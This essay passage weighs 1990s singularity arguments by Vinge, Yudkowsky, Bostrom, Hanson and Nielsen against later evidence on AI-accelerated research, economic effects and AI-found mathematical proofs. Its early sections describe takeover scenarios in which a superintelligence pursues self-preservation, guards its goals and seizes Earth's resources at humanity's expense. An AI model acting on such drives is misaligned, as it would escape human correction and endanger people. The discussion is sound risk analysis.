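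In his comment, Yudkowsky argued that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with the comment and distrusted his reaction because it was so emotional. He observed that many successful ideologies had made the same two claims, whether or not they were true.

### How both men changed their minds

Yudkowsky later stopped relying on moral truth. By 2001 he was writing about how to design a friendly AI, and in an essay published in 2008 he argued that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it could use their atoms for something else. He had come to agree with Bostrom that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, but he still feared that goals written by programmers would go wrong.

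Bostrom came to share that fear. In 1998 he had treated unintended values as the result of a serious mistake, but in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he argued that even careful people could easily produce them. For example, an AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. By then paper clips had replaced park benches as his standard example, and it no longer mattered much why anybody would choose to build such a machine, since people could build one without meaning to. Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher who reviewed the book, summarised Bostrom as saying that advanced AI could be a major threat to human existence and needed heavy regulation.

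In the book, Bostrom also discussed speed more fully, calling a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months to years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff less likely than the others. He wrote that a machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied to it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If the machine supplies most of that effort, and the effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially when the difficulty is constant and faster than that when the difficulty falls. Hanson expected the difficulty to rise, which could cancel the gain from the added effort. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* groups Bostrom and Yudkowsky together as defenders of a possible fast leap.

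Bostrom still thought people could predict something about a superintelligence's motives. They might know which motives its designers had successfully built into it, or whose mind it had started from. If they knew neither, they could consider what would help it achieve almost any goal, such as staying in existence, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring resources. This last method generalises his 1998 colonisation forecast. With it, people can predict that a superintelligence will want the matter they live on, but not how it will use that matter, so the method is better for identifying dangers than for picking a track.

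### Nielsen on the limits of AI

Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and argued that a prediction requires only that some possible futures are more probable than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would defeat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. Nielsen found it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions of this kind about a world with superhuman AI.

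He thought Vinge's singularity depended on three hypotheses:

- Dominant AI: within a few decades, AIs will dominate every area of life in which human superiority has been important.
- Incomprehensibility: if that happens, people cannot predict anything beyond it.
- Defeatist: new technology will make possible anything that physics allows, so there is no point in trying to predict.

He called the first highly questionable and the other two far too pessimistic. Even if AIs could do whatever physics allows, people would still have to find out what physics allows, but they can do much of that in advance.

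His first example was special relativity. Anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past, so physicists have a strong reason to think that no AI will send faster-than-light signals.

His second example, the ban on quantum cloning, follows from a few lines of algebra. Suppose a machine copies a particle in state A, producing AA, and also copies state B, producing BB. Quantum mechanics is linear, so a particle in the combined state A + B produces AA + BB. But two true copies would be (A + B)(A + B) = AA + AB + BA + BB, which is a different state. So no machine can copy every unknown quantum state. Two groups noticed this in 1982 using physics known since the 1920s, so people can discover new limits on future technology without discovering new laws of physics. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from copying ordinary software, though, and that includes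 an AI.

Nielsen's third group of examples came from the theory of computational complexity. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, and in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a similarly limited amount of memory. Nielsen pointed out that nobody had proved these classes different. Whether P equals NP still appears to be an open question in late 2026. In 2025 the computer scientist Ryan Williams proved that a computation of t steps can be done with only about the square root of t units of memory, far less than most experts had thought possible. His result is a step towards separating P from PSPACE, and it also shows that a limit nobody has proved may turn out not to exist.

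As an example of a proven limit, Nielsen chose a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which is to find the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it. If each component is labelled with a 100-digit binary number, the circuit can have about 10³⁰ components, and a computer that evaluates a billion billion of them a second would need about 40,000 years. With 200-digit numbers, it would need far longer than the age of the universe.

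Nielsen wrote that computer scientists had proved that neither classical nor quantum computers could solve Succinct Circuit Value efficiently. The proof covers ordinary computers that follow fixed rules, but he was wrong that one existed for quantum computers. A classical computer can simulate an efficient quantum computation with modest memory, though it may take a very long time, and nobody seems to have ruled out that modest memory is also enough to solve Succinct Circuit Value. Most experts would be astonished if it were. Even a complete proof would apply only to the hardest cases as problems grow, and an AI could often use an approximate answer or avoid the problem.

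Vinge recalled suggesting, perhaps through a fictional character, that after the singularity people could attain any goal they could state and objectively measure. He agreed that Nielsen had found clear but unattainable goals, but he still expected extreme successes.

Limits like these rule out some feats, such as travelling faster than light, but an AI bound by them can still cause many kinds of disaster, for example by designing a plague. Nielsen (2024) wrote in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that understanding the world more deeply gives us ever more power both to improve it and to damage it.

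### Would superhuman AI compete with people?

Nielsen doubted the Dominant AI hypothesis because intelligent beings do not always wish to rule; the physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Humans and bacteria can each be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition, because they mostly occupy different niches. Superintelligent machines might likewise want something that people make little use of. Parts of human life would then go on much as before, and people might even benefit from the machines, as they do from the mould that makes penicillin.

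Vinge liked the comparison and added that people might not recognise such an AI as an intelligence, but mistake it for a force of nature. He suggested that the best superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. "Unfortunately, there might still be second and third rate superhumans stuck in our domains," he wrote. Yudkowsky gave a moderate probability to a similar outcome, in which superintelligences find this universe inhospitable and leave, letting humanity keep its world.

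The comparison with bacteria is too favorable to humans, though, because bacteria are tiny, fast-breeding and almost impossible to eradicate. Large animals that need the same land as people have done much worse, and people need farmland, energy and a narrow range of temperatures. Bostrom's argument about resources also counts against Nielsen. If more matter helps with almost any goal, a superintelligence would have a use for the human niche even if it had no interest in ruling anyone. It would then coexist with people only if it valued them or wanted so little that it never needed the Earth.

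### Predictions about ordinary life

Bostrom predicted that something would probably spread through the galaxy, and Nielsen that it would travel slower than light. Neither prediction would have done much to help someone in 1998 work out whether her grandchildren would have jobs, own their homes or be able to vote. Nielsen conceded that he was not sure people could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve, since they had enough trouble forecasting them in the existing world. His standard for prediction is also easy to meet. Evidence that raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 55 percent makes the future predictable in his sense, but would hardly help anyone plan a life.

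The distant future may in some ways be easier to predict than the next few decades. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Nick Bostrom, describes his view that if history were run again, the industrial revolution might happen elsewhere, much later or only gradually, but after a hundred thousand years people would probably have made the same inventions. The transition to superhuman AI is harder to predict because its outcome depends on who builds what first and how well they do it.

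Conditional predictions would be more useful to her. If a superintelligence needs the Earth's resources and places no value on people, they will probably die, whatever else it wants. If it values them, their lives depend on exactly what it values about them. She would know from this what the builders had to get right before they switched the machine on, though not what her grandchildren's lives would be like.

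## What later evidence says about the speed of change

Hanson asked the email list how many people worked in hardware research because he wanted to know whether more thinking had made computers improve faster. Economists have since collected those figures, and some AI companies now have direct evidence of what happens when machines do part of the thinking. There is less evidence on how quickly AI progress reaches the rest of the economy.

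The evidence would favour Hanson and More if each gain took so much more work than the last that AI only kept progress steady, or if the economy kept its old pace for years after AI became highly capable. It would favour Vinge and Yudkowsky if AI progress kept accelerating as machines did more of the research, and if the rest of the world then changed within months. A single rise in the pace would not decide between the two views, because Hanson allowed for one-time gains and Yudkowsky thought that his first stage, in which progress only speeds up, could last a generation.

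### How fast chip research got harder

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. For computer chips, they used the growth in transistor density, which had doubled about every two years since 1971. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending, including spending on equipment, by the wage of a highly skilled worker. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

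The number of chip researchers rose eighteenfold over about 43 years while the doubling time stayed the same. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), an article on an earlier version of the paper, reports that chip research productivity fell about 6.8 percent a year. Hanson had correctly doubted that doubling times shortened in proportion to the number of researchers.

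But the same figures fit poorly with his conclusion. An eighteenfold rise over 43 years means each doubling took only about 14 percent more research than the one before. In the recursive Moore's law calculation, the researchers think twice as fast after every doubling, so their speed would grow much faster than the amount of research needed, and infinitely many doublings would occur within 4.7 years instead of 4. Hanson's self-improving engineer avoids a runaway if every 1 percent gain makes the next one 1 percent harder. In chip research, a 1 percent gain in density made further progress only about 0.2 percent harder.

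Research also needs equipment and materials, which do not speed up when the researchers do. Suppose that doubling the speed of thought multiplies the total research effort by 2^γ, where γ is thinking's share of research costs. With chip research getting harder at its historical rate, the results are as follows:

| Thinking's share (γ) | Rise in effort at each doubling | Time until the doublings run to infinity |
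| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 times | 4.7 years |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 6.8 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 10.5 years |
| 0.19 | 1.14 times | Never; each doubling takes two years |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a value of 0.7 for research in general, because labour makes up about 70 percent of American research spending.

The calculation shows that the historical rise in difficulty was too small, by itself, to rule out a runaway in computing. It is not a forecast, because it assumes that doubling the transistors on a chip doubles the speed at which a mind thinks, and that somebody can build the factories in time.

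Evidence from the whole American economy is much less favorable to Yudkowsky's argument. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, or more than 5 percent a year. The economy's overall productivity rose by less than 2 percent a year over the same period. At those rates, each doubling of overall productivity takes at least five times as much research as the last. If researchers only thought twice as fast after each doubling, the next one would take them longer. So even if progress in computing kept accelerating, progress in medicine or manufacturing would not necessarily do the same unless the number of machine researchers also grew enormously.

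Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, a chip is about 33 million times as dense as the original, so the next doubling adds about 33 million times as much density as the first did, and it is unsurprising that this takes more people. The objection doesn't affect the calculation above, but it supports Hanson's complaint that Yudkowsky had no clear unit of intelligence, since the same record looks like slowing progress in one unit and rapidly increasing progress in another.

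### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. It hires skilled professionals to attempt each task and records how long they take, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success. This length is human working time, and the model is often several times faster.

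On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. By this measure, software has improved exponentially, contrary to Murphy's Counterpoint.

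The growth rate seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could still be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. However, METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would distort the trend itself.

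Growth has also sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures, apparently beginning with reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. This approach looks like one of the big wins Yudkowsky expected, but human researchers found it, so it is not evidence of feedback. Epoch AI also warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

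Ordinary work inside AI companies is a harder test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. They differ partly because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times are new to the work. An employee who already knows the project would finish sooner, so the same task would count as shorter.

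A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would only postpone a takeoff by about 18 months at METR's rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the benchmarks overstate the speed of progress as well as its current level.

### Whether AI speeds up AI research

Yudkowsky's argument requires that AI accelerate its own development, which longer tasks do not show. METR investigated whether this was happening at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work. METR held about fifteen interviews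 and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

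The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic was close to 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that no observed bottleneck or strongly diminishing return would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part that matters most to Hanson's argument.

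Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much extra research labour it takes to double the pace. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. Capabilities depend on training methods and on computing power. If better methods alone account for the doubled pace, the methods must be improving roughly two to three times as fast as before.
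2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the required increase is perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speedup at about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. Cotra compared hers to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, which is almost exactly Vinge's weak superhumanity applied to a research lab.

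On these numbers, ten times as much effective thinking produces only twice the progress. That supports Hanson and More, who expected experiments and harder ideas to offset much of the gain. But it does not refute Yudkowsky, because better models could raise the tenfold figure.

The outcome depends greatly on how fast the pace of progress rises. Suppose one step is the amount of progress that used to take two years. At today's doubled pace, the next step takes a year. If the pace doubles again with every step, the following ones take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into two years. If the pace instead rises from 2 to 3 to 4 times the old rate, the steps take 12, 8 and 6 months, and progress keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity in a finite time. One year of data is not enough to distinguish these cases. Cotra noted that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration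 implies superintelligence within a year, but the data are equally compatible with a much longer transition.

By contrast, Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development. AI had automated some components, but people remained involved.

A few weeks later the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than a program that rewrites itself unaided.

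Both accounts could be true. AI may do a large share of the work while progress stays on its old trend because the work is getting harder, as happened with computer-aided chip design. The October report is still the better evidence on speed, because it covers the whole research process, while a laboratory can release models more often without making faster progress.

### Where the machines still fall short

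Research also requires deciding what to try, and recent tests suggest that AI is much weaker at this than at writing code. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes one such test. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

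METR found a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it harder to train this kind of judgment because nobody can quickly check whether a choice of research direction was good.

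These results fit Hanson's picture of research better than Yudkowsky's. Today's agents have something like the built-in sense for code that Yudkowsky imagined, but they have not used it to produce good research ideas of their own. Still, two papers and one set of evaluation designs are a small sample.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

Even machines with excellent judgment would have to test their ideas, and AI experiments use a lot of computing power. Whether this prevents runaway progress depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, the scarcer input eventually sets a limit. At 0, extra thinking adds nothing without extra computing.

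Suppose that thinking and computing start out equally important and that the amount of computing stays fixed. A standard production function then gives the following rates of progress, compared with the original rate:

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
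| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity σ from data on AI companies and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, computing and labour are strong substitutes, so a runaway is plausible. Their other model accounted for the growing size of experiments on the largest AI models, which means that a fixed number of chips can run fewer of them, and it gave a σ close to zero. They had too little data to decide between the two.

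METR's result at Anthropic is some evidence that the value of extra thinking is not near zero. If AI labour caused most of the acceleration, then extra thinking helped. But it may have helped only because researchers were scarcer than chips at the time, in which case the benefit would stop once computing became the scarcer input.

Human labour can also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two ways that AI progress helps research. Greater efficiency gets more AI labour out of each chip, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks are complements, a million fast machine workers are of limited use while they wait for a few human decisions, and only greater capability removes that wait. The model leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*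 (2026) includes them. These shortages, and a lack of human labour, can weaken the loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that once AI fully automated AI research, it would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but was unlikely to compress more than ten. Their estimate depends heavily on judgments about quantities that nobody has measured well. If it is roughly right, the transition would be much faster than Max More expected but slower than the hours or weeks that Vinge thought plausible.

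### From AI progress to the wider economy

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in the first part of 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the average growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total.

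These revenues are still small compared with the world economy. At the end of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were earning at a combined rate of roughly $30 billion a year. Eight times that is $240 billion, or about 0.2 percent of world output. Another three years of eightfold growth would bring their revenue to about the size of today's world economy. Either growth slows well before then or the economy changes radically, and the revenue curve alone can't show which. Chislenko's calculation about his son and the giraffe is a useful warning against extrapolating such growth.

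Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that 39 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. People adopted it faster than they had adopted personal computers or the internet. In October 2025 OpenAI said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Sandberg was therefore right that adoption was speeding up in general, at least for a technology that needs no new equipment.

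Output has responded much less. The world economy grew by a little over 3 percent in 2025, an ordinary rate. American output per hour grew by 2 to 3 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with an average of about 2 percent since the Second World War. Hanson's model of an economy in which machines can replace workers gives growth of 45 percent a year, so these figures don't suggest that the world has reached that stage.

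A Danish study helps explain the difference between adoption and output. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in eleven occupations that seemed well suited to AI chatbots, and matched the answers to official records. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average. Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent.

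This is close to what More predicted from the history of office computers. A firm gains little when its staff draft letters faster but wait just as long for approval. But most of these figures describe assistants that help a worker with one task at a time. They also come from 2024 and 2025, and METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic covers the period from October 2025. The figures show that earlier AI progress reached the economy slowly, but they are weaker evidence about agents that can do a day's work or more alone.

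Slow diffusion also does not rule out a later explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid technical progress would drive rapid industrial expansion, and that a fixed lag of a few years between research and its results would delay this expansion but not prevent it. A lag in adoption could have the same effect. If firms always take five years to adopt a new technology, the economy follows the same curve as the technology, five years later. Diffusion protects people from sudden change only if it spreads the change over time, as it does when some firms and countries adopt much later than others.

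The best test between More and Vinge is therefore what happens once machines can do nearly all the work in some industry. Vinge expected the owners of old systems to have little choice but to switch, while More would expect reorganisation, regulation and physical construction to stretch the change over many years. In software development, the industry where AI is strongest, companies have changed their methods within a year or two, but power grids and hospitals will be a harder test of Vinge's view.

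### Vinge's two signs

The first of Vinge's signs was an end to the shortage of scientists and engineers in the best research organisations. In 2025 the best AI researchers were clearly still scarce. Meta was offering some of them pay packages worth more than $100 million, which it would not have done if its machines could do the same work.

The sign may now be partly present for engineers. If Cotra is right, AI has sped up the work of Anthropic's researchers more than hiring any number of people probably could have. Agents can also do the engineering for a research paper by themselves. But people who can choose a good question and recognise a good answer are still scarce, and AI may make them more valuable for a while because each can direct far more work. Vinge's sign will be fully present only when companies stop competing for these people.

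His second sign was permanent unemployment caused by machines. American unemployment was 4.4 percent in December 2025, which is low by historical standards. The best early evidence of displacement concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or grew.

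That is compatible with Vinge's prediction but also with ordinary technological change, in which some occupations shrink while others grow. The Danish records showed no comparable effect, and rising interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies may explain part of the American decline. It also takes a long time to tell whether unemployment is permanent, because the jobs that replace the old ones may not exist yet when the old ones disappear.

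## What later evidence says about human understanding

Hanson thought people could understand superhuman minds if they spent enough time on it, while Vinge expected progress to become harder to understand. There is no mind to study that surpasses people in everything, but some AI systems surpass people in particular fields, and researchers can examine how well people understand those systems' work.

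What later evidence shows depends on what counts as understanding. Suppose an AI states that 8,051 is 83 × 97. Anyone can check this by multiplying. To follow why it is true, a person needs to see that 8,051 is 90² − 7² and that a difference of two squares always splits into two factors, here 90 − 7 and 90 + 7. Someone who can also use the idea elsewhere will see that 9,991, which is 100² − 3², must be 97 × 103. Mathematicians in 2026 have been much quicker at checking AI proofs than at following them or using their ideas.

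### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that the proof came as 17,374,215 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with a four-page note that did not contain the argument. Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the proof. His position was much like that of Sullivan's chief executive, whose company produces things that no single person fully understands.

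Checking took about a day. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules. Volunteers rebuilt the proof on their own computers and ran it through the kernel and several independently written checkers. They also had to confirm that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, because the kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. The statement was already in Lean's public library of mathematics. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and the library certified both the statement and the proof. *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking* (2026) later repeated the verification on a different type of processor.

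So mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before anyone had written an explanation for human readers. With an earlier result of Claude's on the same subject, Alpöge and a colleague had studied the argument to understand it while Claude and another Anthropic employee produced a version for Lean to check.

The Lean proof is less alien than its length makes it look, because the length reflects how Claude writes Lean more than how hard the ideas are. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge had joked about a paper of 250,000 pages. The true figure was about 60,000, and he bet that most of it would turn out to be unnecessary. Five days after the release, there was a version with about 76,000 lines of code, which *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026) traces to a rewrite by Sernau with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic.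 In September, Claude had also written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with more than 13 million lines, although mathematicians have had a readable proof since 1995.

People have begun to follow the argument. Fukui mentions a 265-page guide that reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but does not prove them. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) presents a conventional proof of a broader version of the hypothesis, which Alpöge had also proved. Liu follows Sernau's arrangement but relies only on existing mathematical literature, not on the Lean code. The proof is more than 550 pages long and draws on several specialised fields, so few mathematicians are likely to know all of them well.

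Other mathematicians now have to read and understand such accounts. On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement historic but said the path to "rigorous human understanding" would probably be arduous. The institute offers a million dollars for a solution, and its rules address both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

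This looks like Vinge's milder claim, but two weeks is too short to judge. Mathematicians needed about three years to work through Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which he had written himself. It is also too early to know whether they can use Claude's ideas on other problems. They can use the result immediately without understanding the proof, because many theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

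### A proof that experts worked through

Researchers have got much further with the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run and that Lean accepted it.

The conjecture is about how much faster quantum computers can answer yes-or-no questions about random strings of bits. If a quantum computer looks at its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that every such polynomial has an influential bit unless it is nearly constant. A bit's influence is the change in the polynomial when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. The startup gives this example with four bits:

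f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 when x₂ is 1 and doesn't change it when x₂ is 0, so its influence is 0.02. The same holds for x₂.

If there is always an influential bit, an ordinary computer can simulate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, finds the most influential bit in the polynomial that remains, and repeats this until the polynomial is almost constant. For most inputs, the number of bits it reads grows only as a fixed power of T, so the quantum computer has no exponential advantage.

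Four experts who had proved a special case of this conclusion in August read the proof and then explained it to others. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) bases its account on certificates. A certificate for an input assigns a weight to each bit. If the polynomial has a different value at another input, the two inputs must differ in bits whose weights add up to at least the difference in value. Earlier researchers had shown that low-degree polynomials have certificates with a small total weight. The new proof shows that any function with small certificates has an influential bit, whatever its degree. Blanc and colleagues divide the proof into four main steps and relate each to earlier human work.

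They fully understood the argument, since they could rearrange it, say which parts were new, and decide what to leave out. They proved a weaker result to make the exposition clearer. The guaranteed influence falls with the twelfth power of the degree in the exposition, but with the sixth power in the original 60-page paper, Turturean's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026).

Another group soon used the central idea. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder had spent four months on the problem with ChatGPT's help but lacked one ingredient, which Turturean's inequality about certificates supplied. Four days after he posted his paper, they had a proof a few pages long. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) includes their own derivation of the part they needed and a more general bound. They were working on the same conjecture, so this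 does not show that the idea will help with other problems.

This case lends some support to Hanson's view. The system found a proof that specialists had sought since 2008, and people with the right background understood it within weeks. But they were among the best-prepared readers, and they had help from Anthropic's public models. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He trusted it because Lean had certified it and other experts had understood it.

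### More proofs than readers

Some AI proofs fall between these two cases. Henry Yuen, who studies quantum complexity, discussed one of OpenAI's proofs in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. He wrote that he had "no idea" whether some broader theory would have made its approach obvious, or what else its techniques could prove. He spent about an hour asking ChatGPT such questions, but its answers frustrated him because they mixed the jargon of several fields. How the proof was written also disappointed him. Better writing could fix that, but the missing context may be harder to supply, because an AI can find a proof without first developing a theory around it.

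AI may also produce results faster than experts can absorb them. Aaronson said he was fatigued by a "neverending buffet" of solutions and wondered when, if ever, there would be time to digest them. Suppose that AI produces ten important proofs a month and the experts can absorb four. After a year they are 72 proofs behind, although they could have understood any one of them. Sullivan had similarly warned in 1998 that a detailed understanding of a superhuman mind might be obsolete by the time people reached it.

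STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because of AI. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A difficult proof used to be good evidence that its authors understood the subject. STOC now requires a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their names. Authors and reviewers may still use AI. The public list had 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as the conference used to receive.

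The video is a weak test of whether an author understands the proof, which Lean cannot check. An author can rehearse an explanation that an AI has written, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a step is necessary. The committee was concerned that authors could now publish without making the effort to understand their proofs, so the rule doesn't show whether AI proofs are beyond human understanding.

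### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggested that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. Move 37 was a strange-looking move that the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Board games are useful here because programs have been far better than people at them for years, so people have had time to learn from the programs.

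Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach such ideas deliberately in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025). They used AlphaZero, a chess program that Google DeepMind had trained entirely by having it play against itself. Hanson had supposed that if new minds used concepts nobody had developed yet, people could still learn them. Schut and colleagues tested a small version of this in four stages:

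1. They searched for candidate concepts. AlphaZero's neural network represents a position as a long list of numbers, and they looked for patterns in these numbers that separated the line of play it preferred from worse lines it had considered.
2. They kept only teachable concepts. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a candidate, and kept the candidate if that version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind.
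3. They kept only new concepts, meaning those that fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between people.
4. They taught the remaining concepts to four top grandmasters. Each player first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices in them, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the last set than in the first. Because the last set used new positions, it tested whether they could use an idea, not just remember an answer.

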